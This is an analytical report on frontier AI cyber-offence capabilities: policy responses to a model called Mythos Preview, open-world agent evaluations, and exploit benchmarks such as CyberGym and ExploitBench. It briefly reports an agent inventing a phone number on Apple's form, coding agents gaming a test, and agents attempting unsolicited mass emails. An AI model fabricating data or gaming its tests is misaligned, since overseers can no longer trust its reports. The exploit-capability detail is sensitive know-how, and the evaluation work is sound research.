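| CISA directives (June order) | Defences of government systems | Civilian federal agencies |
| Clearinghouse for flaws (June order) | Unpatched software | The Treasury must create it, companies may join |
| Prosecution of AI-assisted hacking (June order) | Attackers | Everyone, under existing criminal law |
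| Classified benchmark and early access (June order) | Models | Agencies must offer it, developers may join |
| CAISI agreements | Models | Developers that have agreed |
| September accord | Companies' control of their models | Six companies, voluntarily |

The US measures place almost all their new duties on the government itself. Better defences offer protection no matter who builds the next capable model, even if it is a foreign developer that would never submit it to the NSA. They take time to put in place, though, as the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws shows. Testing models and staggering their release can give defenders more time, but only if the developer cooperates.

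### How much the demonstration caused

The evidence that the announcement prompted a government response is strongest for the bank meeting, which happened the same day and was about Mythos Preview. The June order does not mention Anthropic or any model. News outlets and law firms commonly name Mythos Preview as a cause of the order, but they are inferring this from the timing and the public debate.

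The order's contents are better evidence of the demonstration's influence. Section 3 covers computer security but not biology, although CAISI was already testing for both. Giving "trusted partners" early access resembles Project Glasswing, and the clearinghouse would address the bottleneck in verifying and patching that Anthropic had described in May. The demonstration probably had a strong influence on what the order covered and when it appeared.

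The Mythos announcement had less influence on the basic approach. Voluntary pre-release tests had existed since 2024. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) refers to months of reported debate inside the administration, some of which may have come before Mythos Preview, since the model was only eight weeks old on 2 June. The government also consulted AI companies and banks while writing the order. Trump's stated concern about China and the reported intervention by Sacks explain why the review period fell from 90 days to 30, while no known evidence about the model does.

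Without Mythos Preview, the government might still have expanded its tests in 2026, since other models were improving too. But it would have had less reason to start with a classified cyber benchmark, or to do it in 60 days. It is odd that the government responded by commissioning another benchmark, since Anthropic's most alarming evidence came from real software. The classified process may include tests on real software, but outsiders can't tell.

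### Why GPT-5.5 drew less alarm

A few weeks after the Mythos announcement, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview on AISI's tests. OpenAI released it to the public, and it caused much less alarm. If officials had been responding only to measured ability, they should have reacted similarly to both models.

Part of the difference may be due to the models themselves, since Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5. But Epoch AI published that estimate in June, after GPT-5.5 came out, so it cannot explain the public reaction at the time of the release. Officials may have known more from private briefings.

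Novelty is a simpler explanation. Regulators had already warned the banks by the time GPT-5.5 appeared, and another emergency meeting would have repeated the same advice. The second model to reach a given level of capability is also less surprising than the first, even though it may increase the risk more if anyone can use it.

Mythos Preview also came with examples that people outside the field could understand. A bank executive may not know what a capture-the-flag benchmark score means, but can understand that a flaw survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Such examples make a danger easier to grasp, but they don't show how far one model is ahead of another.

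Anthropic's decision to withhold the model probably mattered more. The company's willingness to give up sales suggested that it believed its own warning, although it may also have benefited from the publicity. Governments also had to find out which of their banks and agencies had access and what the rest should do, which was not necessary with GPT-5.5 because it was released publicly.

However, restricted access does not cause alarm by itself. OpenAI also offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security teams, which The Next Web describes as a direct response to Mythos Preview, but it did not become a comparable political event. It lacked the novelty and the list of famous flaws. Since Mythos Preview had all these features at once, comparing it with two OpenAI models cannot show how much each feature contributed. A lack of novelty seems to best explain why there was no second emergency meeting,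 and Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview seems to best explain the continuing concern in Europe.

OpenAI's models may also have influenced policy, although they caused less alarm. Mondaq (2026) names GPT-5.5-Cyber together with Mythos as a catalyst for the June order. Similar results from a second company would have made it harder to dismiss the Mythos announcement as publicity.

### Acting on an announcement

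Supporters of the officials can point out that waiting for independent confirmation would have used up the time defenders needed. Later checks also supported the claim that mattered most to the banks, that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. How much evidence a government needs should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A needless warning would have meant some extra meetings and early security work for the banks. A compulsory licence could have delayed many useful models, and on this point the final order was much less strict than some officials had considered.

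Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all praised the order. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it "gets the balance right". Their praise is weak evidence that the order was good, because the companies helped to shape it and a voluntary scheme places little burden on them.

Critics can object that governments set their agenda in response to an unverified announcement from a company with a commercial interest. The Next Web notes that Anthropic was selling AI products to banks while warning them about AI-powered attacks, and that it had started a $1.5 billion joint venture with investment firms. An official who heard only from the company would have had trouble telling how much of the warning reflected real danger and how much was marketing.

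But this administration had little reason to flatter Anthropic. Shortly before the announcement, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the decision. Officials who took Anthropic's warning seriously during the dispute had probably found it convincing. The critics have a stronger case about the months that followed. The government had time to test Mythos Preview and publish a summary, as AISI did in Britain, but CAISI stopped publishing instead. As a result, most public evidence in the United States about dangerous cyber capabilities still comes from companies that sell the models or tools based on them.

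The same dispute gave critics a reason to distrust the government's role in choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. Published criteria would make such misuse harder to hide. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write these criteria and base them on what an organisation does.

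### Banks and countries without the model

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, but most defenders did not get one. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank with access at first. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY Mellon got access later, while eurozone banks still had none on 8 May, according to a source who spoke to S&P Global. The Bank of England would not comment on whether any UK bank had access. The Next Web reported that most central banks and governments also lacked access.

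Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that Chinese companies would need six to twelve months to build models with similar abilities. If he was right, each month an organisation went without access used up a twelfth to a sixth of the time available. But each additional organisation with access would have given attackers another place from which to steal or misuse the model. Limiting access to a small group at first was therefore defensible for a few weeks, but became harder to justify the longer it lasted.

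The excluded banks still benefited from some of the work. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the software can install the patch. ING and UBS, two large European banks, stayed in contact with technology suppliers that were testing the model. But suppliers cannot repair a bank's own code, and many banks depend on fragmented systems, some decades old. Attackers can also study a patch to learn how to exploit systems that have not been updated. A small institution with few security staff may be the last to install a patch and so face the greatest risk of such an attack.

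Other tools reduced the disadvantage for banks without access to Mythos Preview. AISLE and others were finding serious flaws without it, and any bank could buy access to GPT-5.5 once that model was released. Anthropic also expanded its programme in June and October. These alternatives weaken the claim that excluded banks were defenceless, though they were less useful to organisations without the staff to check a model's findings.

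The June order addresses this problem at home by calling for CISA to help smaller institutions get access to security tools and models, but it contains no equivalent for foreign banks or allied governments. It also gives American officials a say in which organisations receive a participating developer's model early, so a bank in Frankfurt or Tokyo may need approval from both the US government and the developer.

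## Single tasks carried out in the real world

Much of the evidence that alarmed governments in April came from a few results on real software, which Anthropic had selected and written up itself. Kapoor and colleagues argue that one-off tests can provide useful evidence if researchers plan, document and report them properly. In their method, open-world evaluation, an agent works on a long, messy task in a real setting, and people then study its logs (the record of what it did and wrote) to find out how it succeeded or failed. The group, which includes researchers from AISI, has started a project called CRUX and plans to run a new evaluation every month or two.

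### What counts as an open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations along five dimensions. They look at the overall pattern, because no single dimension settles the matter.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Isolated test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
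| Number of tasks | Large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | People only set up the environment | People may remove obstacles unrelated to the ability under test |
| Method of evaluation | One average score | Close reading of the logs |

An evaluation can therefore qualify even if it takes place in isolation. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. The agents worked in a closed environment, but they spent two weeks on a single task, and Carlini examined the result in detail instead of computing an average score.

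Work on real software does not always count as an evaluation. The main purpose of Anthropic's Firefox search was to fix flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues would count such work only if someone had systematically and publicly documented the agent's role. In a longer essay from April, they add that the record should also cover what the human experts did. Documentation seems a better criterion than purpose, because an evaluator can learn a lot from a well-documented bug hunt but can't tell from a bare list of confirmed flaws who did what or how many attempts failed.

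### Publishing an iPhone app

In the first CRUX experiment, researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Benchmarks already test coding, so the researchers were more interested in the rest of the job, such as obtaining certificates, putting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's forms and dealing with its reviewers. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose scaffold. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers checked on it once a day and logged every time they had to step in.

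The agent was told that it was being evaluated and that avoidable requests for help would be counted. A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently. This is a serious problem for tests of honesty or obedience but a smaller one for tests of ability, because an agent that gets an app published has shown that it can, even if it knew about the test.

The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, completed the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People intervened five times during the run. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or faults in the setup. For example, Apple blocks simulated clicks on its two-factor login prompts, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart. The other was avoidable. The agent could not find login details that the researchers had already given it, and asked for help. After a researcher made a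 suggestion, it found a stored access key and carried on.

The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission accounted for $25, and almost all the rest paid for checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, gave the checks to subagents that did not need its entire history and began keeping shorter notes. This cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the higher rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

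The agent's most worrying action was making up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, using a number reserved for fiction. A pass/fail score would have recorded one success and missed this, and the researchers discovered it only when they reviewed the logs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the same agent had asked for help with its login details, so it is hard to predict when it will ask and when it will invent something. Their own rule about avoidable help may have encouraged the agent to make up the number.

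The score would also not have reflected defects in the app. Its sound switch does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so approval is only a rough sign of quality. Because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the experiment did not test whether the agent could respond to a rejection.

A benchmark that allowed no human help could have been just as misleading. The agent would probably have failed at Apple's login prompt and scored zero, even though it could do nearly all of the job.

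The danger in this case is spam. Setting up the agent took about eight hours of human work and $50, but a spammer would need to do that only once. At $25 each, a thousand apps would cost $25,000, plus the cost of monitoring their reviews. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published. One success was enough to justify the warning, though it could not show how many such apps would get through.

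### Two searches for flaws in government systems

The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a larger test that bears more directly on security. In a month of weekly hackathons, teams used frontier models to search public code from across government for unknown flaws. The results came out in June 2026. Specialists from AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre helped, but each team built its own tools. One team passed each code repository through six AI stages, with each stage checking and challenging the previous one. A team member then checked every line and dealt with the false positives. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then gave their output to a model as leads.

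The teams reported 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could let an attacker bypass a login, expose data or run code. In one repository behind an important government service, an outsider could post a comment written so that part of it ran as code on the machine that handled the project's automated jobs. The attacker might then have stolen access tokens and tampered with the repository. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

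The models used £13,000 worth of tokens across nine government organisations and produced 407 findings, at about £32 each. That is cheap, but the average is hard to interpret because the centre does not say how many findings were critical or new, or how many false alarms people had to reject. Departments already knew about some of the flaws and had other protections in place. The £32 also excludes staff time. If each finding took an hour to check, one person would have needed about ten weeks to check them all, not counting false alarms.

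The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concludes that how a team uses a model matters more than which model it uses. This fits Fort's argument that a good system can make up for a cheaper model when searching for flaws. But the case study doesn't compare models side by side, so it is weak evidence on that point.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* explains more about false alarms. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a test version of the institute's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The test version had the same defences as the real platform but no real users or data. The staff assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or steal credentials, so the test provides little evidence about breaking in from outside.

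The simplest method was to have a commercial coding agent read the source code. It took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of high or critical severity, but it was also the noisiest. An engineer who knew the code found that many of the problems were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and in other cases the model had missed a protection elsewhere in the code. AISI gives no false-alarm rate, but reports that sorting the findings took so much of its most experienced engineers' time that this became the most labour-intensive method.

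The other two methods let a model act on the running system, either alone or under a security researcher who approved each action. Both found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could understand the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. These methods took more work to set up, but their results were more conclusive, presumably because reaching forbidden data proves that the flaw is real.

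This test also included working alarms, which the earlier tests of Mythos Preview had lacked. A basic commercial system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system detected unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI doesn't report whether those alerts would have come early enough for someone to stop the attack.

### Objections to relying on a few runs

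The obvious objection to all three tests is their small size. With one success in one attempt, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and also accept that other researchers could not repeat a run exactly. They reply that an open-world evaluation is meant to show the best an agent can do, which does not require a large sample. This is a good answer as long as nobody uses the result to predict how often agents will succeed.

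Small samples also make it impossible to rank models reliably. If two agents each try a task once and only one succeeds, luck may explain the difference. The setting also changes over time, since a later agent may find hints or even a full solution online. Kapoor and colleagues therefore advise against using open-world evaluations to rank models. A developer who needs to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one still needs benchmarks or many repeated runs.

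Human help makes it hard to say how much credit the agent deserves. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which two coding agents had to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both gamed the test when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance. Kapoor and colleagues argue that help is useful for getting past incidental obstacles, and that a careful record lets readers judge how independent the agent was. But readers can't tell from a record of a hint what the agent would have done without it.

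Selective publication is harder to deal with, because readers cannot correct for failures they never hear about. For instance, a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the ones that get in. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the second CRUX experiment. Their best answer to it is that they published a failure of their own.

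Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues report all five of their runs, including two pilots and a rerun with another model, and list three human interventions. They also asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors.

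Here, too, a pass/fail score would have hidden the agents' success in engineering and their failure in judgement, both of which matter for assessing how close AI is to automating AI research. The agents handled nearly all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty computing environments. But they did badly because they gave up on promising ideas after small tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of trying a new approach.

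An evaluation that reports a failure can still be biased. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Members of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, so a failure supported their views, much as a success would support a developer's marketing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and recommend that people with different expectations run such evaluations. They also released most of their material for others to check.

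### Six recommendations for reporting

Kapoor and colleagues first ask evaluators to state which ability they are measuring and what would follow from a success. Carlini's compiler shows why. It could compile the Linux kernel, but users complained that it failed on "hello world", the usual beginner's program. It impressed people who wanted to know whether agents could work productively for weeks, but not those who wanted a usable compiler. A claim that a model can "hack" would cause similar confusion if it did not specify whether the model had found a flaw, exploited it or broken into a defended network.

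They also recommend recording when, why and how people intervene. Readers need the reasons because intervening involves judgement, such as deciding whether the agent or the scaffold caused a crash.

The third recommendation is to analyse the logs and publish them, so that outsiders can check the conclusions even if they can't repeat the run. Logs of long tasks can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, so one team may well miss something. But in security, the log of a successful attack may contain instructions for repeating it. An evaluator could withhold the log until the flaw is fixed and let an independent reviewer read it in the meantime.

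Kapoor and colleagues suggest that a second agent monitor the first one as it works, because log analysis comes too late to prevent harm. In AI Village, a long-running multi-agent experiment, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A monitor might have caught those attempts, and might also have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it.

Dry runs help by exposing faults in the setup before they spoil the result. The researchers did two before the iPhone experiment and stopped both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

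Lastly, they recommend reporting cost alongside capability, since many agents do better with a larger budget. Readers can then judge whether more money would probably have led to more progress.

The two British security tests only partly follow this advice. Both give token costs and describe what people did, but neither provides logs, the number of runs or staff hours. The number of attempts probably deserves its own heading, but it isn't one of the six.

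### Why attempts and cost both matter

Suppose a company announces that its model broke into a system for £150. If every attempt cost £150 and exactly one succeeded, the announcement would be true in each of these cases:

| Attempts | Total cost | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £150 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 10 | £1,500 | 0.25% to 45% |
| 100 | £15,000 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | £150,000 | 0.003% to 0.56% |

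A reader who knows only the price of the successful attempt can't tell these cases apart. Adding the total cost makes the result much more informative than the £150 alone, even without the number of attempts. AISI reports that its whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, so finding the five-step route cost less than that, however many runs failed.

Even complete reports would not be enough if only successful teams published them. If twenty teams each made one attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A successful team could truthfully report one success in one attempt, and readers would never learn about the teams that failed. Teams could prevent this by registering their attempts in advance or publishing their failures.

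The cost per success can also hide a difference that matters to defenders. Suppose one model succeeds in half of its attempts at £150 each, and another in 1% of its attempts at £3 each. Both cost £300 per success on average. Now suppose that each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out. If $p$ is the chance of success per attempt and $d$ the chance that a failure raises the alarm, the chance of succeeding before getting caught is

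$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}.$$

This is 95% for the first model and 17% for the second. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker has only one target. An attacker who didn't care which organisation to break into could move on after each alarm, which would make the second model almost as useful as the first.

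## Repeatable tests on real software and devices

Single tasks on live systems can't rank models reliably, so several groups have built tests from preserved copies of real programs, flaws included. Within each test, every model gets the same starting point and goal. The tests differ most in how much the model knows at the start, and the meaning of a score depends largely on that.

### From a description to a crash

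*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, all of them memory errors found by Google's OSS-Fuzz service. In the main version of the task, the model gets the unpatched source code and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. A program then runs that input on both the unpatched and patched software, and counts a success only if the unpatched version crashes and the patched one does not.

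The best score on the full set of tasks in the original CyberGym paper was 17.9%, by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a random fifth of the tasks when it could reason at length. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached 83%. Wang, Shi and colleagues checked 300 tasks by hand and found the descriptions good enough in 96% of them, so the highest attainable score may be slightly below 100%. CyberGym therefore has little room left to distinguish the strongest models.

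The rise in scores may overstate the models' progress, because the test conditions probably changed too. The main runs in 2025 stopped after 100 steps, whereas developers who report scores today choose their own settings. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares models on the full set, using a common set-up for open-weight models but developers' own figures for closed ones.

Training data that described the flaws could also have raised the models' scores. Wang, Shi and colleagues compared four models' success on flaws published before and after each model's training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference. But they had only 88 to 142 newer flaws per model, and GPT-4.1's score fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The check won't be useful for models trained on data from 2026, because the newest flaw in the set dates from April 2025.

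Wang, Shi and colleagues also checked whether CyberGym scores track the discovery of new flaws. They gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the current source code of 431 projects and no other information. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, including four that both found. GPT-5 had also scored higher on CyberGym, at 22.0% compared with about 9% for GPT-4.1. The researchers concluded that the benchmark is "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities".

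GPT-5 was almost certainly better at finding new flaws. It found 18 that GPT-4.1 missed, while GPT-4.1 found three that GPT-5 missed. If the models had been equally good, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 600 times. But this is only one comparison, and a meaningless score would still have ranked the two models correctly half the time. Both models also scored near the bottom of the scale, so the result is little evidence of whether a rise from 70% to 80% means more discoveries. The main task also gives models far more help than they would have when searching for unknown flaws. Without the description, GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), covers the whole process from finding a flaw to patching it.

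### From a crash to a working attack

Three sets of tests from May and June 2026 measure what a model can do with a flaw someone has already found. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) focuses on V8. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests on recent patches for Firefox and Windows.

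| Test | Size | What the model gets | What it has to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws | Source code and a description | A crash caused by the right flaw |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Running code without permission |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws | Source code, a description and the patch | Up to 16 steps, ending with running code of its choice |
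| Anthropic's Firefox test | 18 patches | The patch, a severity rating and compiled versions from before and after | A crash, then running code |
| Anthropic's Windows test | 21 patches | Compiled versions from before and after, their differences and Microsoft's notice | A crash, then full control from an ordinary account |

Mythos Preview solved 157 of ExploitGym's tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). Each had one two-hour attempt per task, with the targets' usual protections turned off. GPT-5.4 came next with 54, and no other model solved more than 15. The time limit lowered Mythos Preview's score, since it was still solving new tasks when the researchers let it run for six hours. They did not give GPT-5.5 the extra time. The models ran with their own safeguards disabled, and when the researchers restored OpenAI's normal filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit.

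A solution counts only if the model uses the flaw it was given, but models often broke in through a different one. With those successes included, Mythos Preview had 226 and GPT-5.5 had 210, which shrinks Mythos Preview's lead from 31% to 8%. The larger totals are arguably the better measure of danger, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works.

An AI judge decided which flaw each model had used. For Mythos Preview, the only judge was a Claude model. In a comparison with human experts, that judge had wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used unrelated flaws. At that rate, it would have added about five successes to Mythos Preview's total, too few to explain the lead. Wang, Schiller and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic write in their own account of the test that all models had identical prompts.

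Wang, Schiller and colleagues then reran the solved tasks with standard protections on, such as the V8 sandbox and the random placement of programs in memory. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 tasks again, GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120, GPT-5.4 solved 3 of its 54, and the remaining models solved none. The protections stopped most of these attacks, but they stopped a smaller share for Mythos Preview, the strongest model, than for any other. Part of the drop may be due to chance, since a model can fail a task it has solved before even when nothing has changed. A second run without protections would have shown how much.

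Lee and Brumley kept V8's protections on from the start. They divided an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, and wrote an automatic check for each, so a model that stops just short of a complete attack still gets credit. Each of the nine models reached the faulty code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws. Only Mythos Preview regularly completed attacks, doing so for 18 flaws.

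GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in the standard set-up and one in OpenAI's own Codex software. Lee and Brumley limited the number of steps but not the cost, which gave Mythos Preview an advantage, since its average run cost $204, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5. Giving GPT-5.5 more runs would probably not have closed the gap, though, because it had nine attempts at each flaw across three set-ups and completed only that one attack.

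Starting conditions make a large difference even for the same model and target program. With protections on, Mythos Preview completed attacks on 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but only 9% of those in ExploitGym (17 of 185). ExploitBench supplied the patch, which shows where the programmers made their mistake, and allowed three attempts. Google also offers $10,000 for a working exploit of each flaw in ExploitBench, while many of ExploitGym's flaws were found by automated testing and may not be exploitable. ExploitGym's figure is probably also somewhat too low, because the researchers turned protections on only for tasks the model had already solved.

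ExploitBench stayed useful for less than four months. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 100%. A commentary on the launch, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, adds that the model scored 39.0% on a version with flaws from only the previous three months. The model may have memorized older flaws, or the recent ones may be harder. Running an older model on both versions would help separate these explanations, because its training data would contain none of the recent flaws.

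### How quickly a patch becomes an attack

Xiao and colleagues tested how quickly models could turn patches into attacks on software that had not been updated. Each model had three attempts at each flaw.

Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 Firefox flaws and wrote working exploits for eight. Opus 4.8, a generally available Anthropic model, triggered 11 and exploited two with its safeguards off. On Windows, where the models had no source code, Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws and gained full control of the machine with eight of them. No other model gained full control.

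The tests were cheap enough to repeat, so Xiao and colleagues also measured reliability. In 50 more attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview triggered seven of them every time, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one. For each of Mythos Preview's seven, the 95% confidence interval puts its true success rate at 93% or higher.

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, apparently including failed attempts. Mythos Preview's first Firefox exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours, but these times are harder to interpret because they use the fastest attempt for each flaw and assume that an attacker works on all the flaws at once. Even if the work took much longer, the exploits would typically have been ready before Firefox users received the fix, since the median gap between a public fix and the release containing it was 19 days.

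An attacker would still have had more to do, because the Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser and the Windows test began with an ordinary account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator could now do this work with "no specialized expertise". That goes beyond their evidence, because specialists at Anthropic built the set-up and no novices took part.

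In May, Cheng and colleagues used a test in which the model must find the flaw as well as exploit it. The test consists of 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that real attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. In a simulation with up to eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million. The next-best Anthropic model took about $20 million. The dollar figures show how much damage an attacker could do, but a few contracts that hold a lot of money can dominate the total, so the 75% difference between the models doesn't measure their difference in skill.

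### Searching without a description

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives models much less information. The test, built at Fudan University in Shanghai, includes 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and eight simulated company networks containing 156 machines. In the hardest version, the model gets only the address of the application or of a network entry point.

GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems tested, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. Since the hints doubled the web score, much of the difficulty probably lay in finding where to look, a step that benchmarks such as ExploitGym leave out. The systems also found some flaws that weren't part of the test, including a zero-day in the popular program ComfyUI.

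Some of the networks include defensive software and decoy machines that reveal an intruder. The systems sometimes got past the defences, but they also set off decoys and left warning signs. Liu and colleagues have published the networks and the tools for running them. Outsiders can't get either for the UK government's best-known range. Because the networks are public, later models may have trained on the answers.

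### A benchmark with no planted flaw

The security company Irregular tries to avoid this problem by using systems for which nobody has a solution. Its *FrontierCyber* describes a set of challenges on real phones, routers, databases and online services with their usual defences. Irregular does not plant flaws in these systems or tell the model where to look. Some challenges use older software with known flaws, and Irregular labels those separately because they test whether a model can exploit flaws, but not whether it can find them.

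Each challenge has three parts. The environment is the target system, including its settings and defences. Even one additional app or service can open or close a route of attack. The objective is the result the model must achieve, such as reading the contacts on a phone. A hidden value, which the model can get only by reaching the objective, proves success. The configuration sets the starting position, the tools and information available, and the limit on time or tokens.

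In one challenge, the model starts with the access of an ordinary phone app that has no special permissions, and has to copy a file from the Downloads folder. It may use any route, but every model starts with the same access and must copy the same file. Copying a file is also closer to what an attacker wants than listing flaws. A real flaw may be useless for a particular goal, for example because the faulty code never runs in the target's normal settings.

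When a challenge has no known solution, Irregular can't know in advance how difficult it is. It estimates the difficulty from factors such as the programming language, how thoroughly experts have already searched the software, how strong the software's protections are and how many steps an attack would probably need. It then puts the challenge into one of four bands from Easy to Elite. After the runs, it checks the estimate against what the models achieved and how they did it. A single estimate can be badly wrong, so Irregular draws conclusions only from a large set of challenges.

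Failures are harder to interpret than in the other benchmarks. A model that misses a planted flaw has failed at something possible, but if every model fails to break into an up-to-date phone, the challenge may be either very difficult or impossible. Irregular accepts this ambiguity in exchange for realism. Correcting difficulty ratings after the runs creates another risk, since a challenge may look easy only because the models tested happen to share the skill it needs.

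Irregular also gives credit for partial progress, such as finding a real flaw without reaching the objective. To detect such progress, it hides markers in the system. For example, a phone's browser should not be able to learn which other apps are on the phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past a barrier. Automatic checks can confirm a complete success, but assessing partial progress often requires expert judgement, with help from an AI grader calibrated against experts. Scores for partial progress are therefore less objective than those for full solutions.

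In the first runs, models found previously unknown flaws in several systems, and one model combined several flaws to reach private information on a mobile device. Irregular published no scores with this description. The company later tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

### Why a June run and a September run do not compare

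Real software changes, so Irregular ties each result to a snapshot, a dated version of the benchmark that fixes the challenges, software versions, objectives, configurations and scoring rules. Even on the same snapshot, a June run of one model and a September run of another are not comparable, because a challenge gets easier when information about a flaw becomes public.

Suppose a snapshot has 100 challenges and model A solves 20 in June. Over the summer, researchers publish flaws that can be used to solve 15 of the challenges. In September, model B solves 30 on the same snapshot. If B found all the flaws it used itself, it is clearly better than A. If it knew the published flaws from its training data, it may have solved only 15 challenges with flaws it found itself, fewer than A did. The scores would be 20 for A and 30 for B in either case.

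Updating the software before the September run would remove some routes and make the affected challenges harder, so B would face a different test from A.

Irregular's answer is to run both models on the same snapshot at the same time. To follow progress over a year, a developer must therefore keep running its older models on new snapshots. The comparison works best on fully updated software, in which the makers have fixed the published flaws. On an older version, the model with more recent training data could still have an advantage.

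### A planted flaw and a real one

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) compares planted and real flaws directly. The American consulting firm tested 18 models on finding flaws and on breaking into a company network. In the first test, models analysed compiled software without its source code. One target was a small program with a planted flaw, and the other was a large library in real use with a real, unpublished flaw. Booz Allen reports that models scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, but all nine leading models it tested on the real one scored zero.

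Yet the same paragraph states that Anthropic's leading models identified the real flaw and that Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out the contradiction and suggests that the zero describes the scoring and not every attempt. The firm's ranking also gives eight of the 18 models a total of zero for finding flaws, so the near-perfect results on the planted flaw can't apply to all of them.

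The comparison also changes two things at once, because the planted flaw was in a small program and the real one was in a large library. Models may have missed the real flaw because of the amount of code, not because the flaw was real. Planting a flaw in the large library would have helped separate these explanations. The test shows at most that several models could find an easy planted flaw and that most of them missed one difficult real flaw.

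The result is also becoming outdated. Booz Allen (2026) ranked 30 models in a 28 October update and put Claude Opus 5 first, with "a new high" for finding flaws in real-world software.

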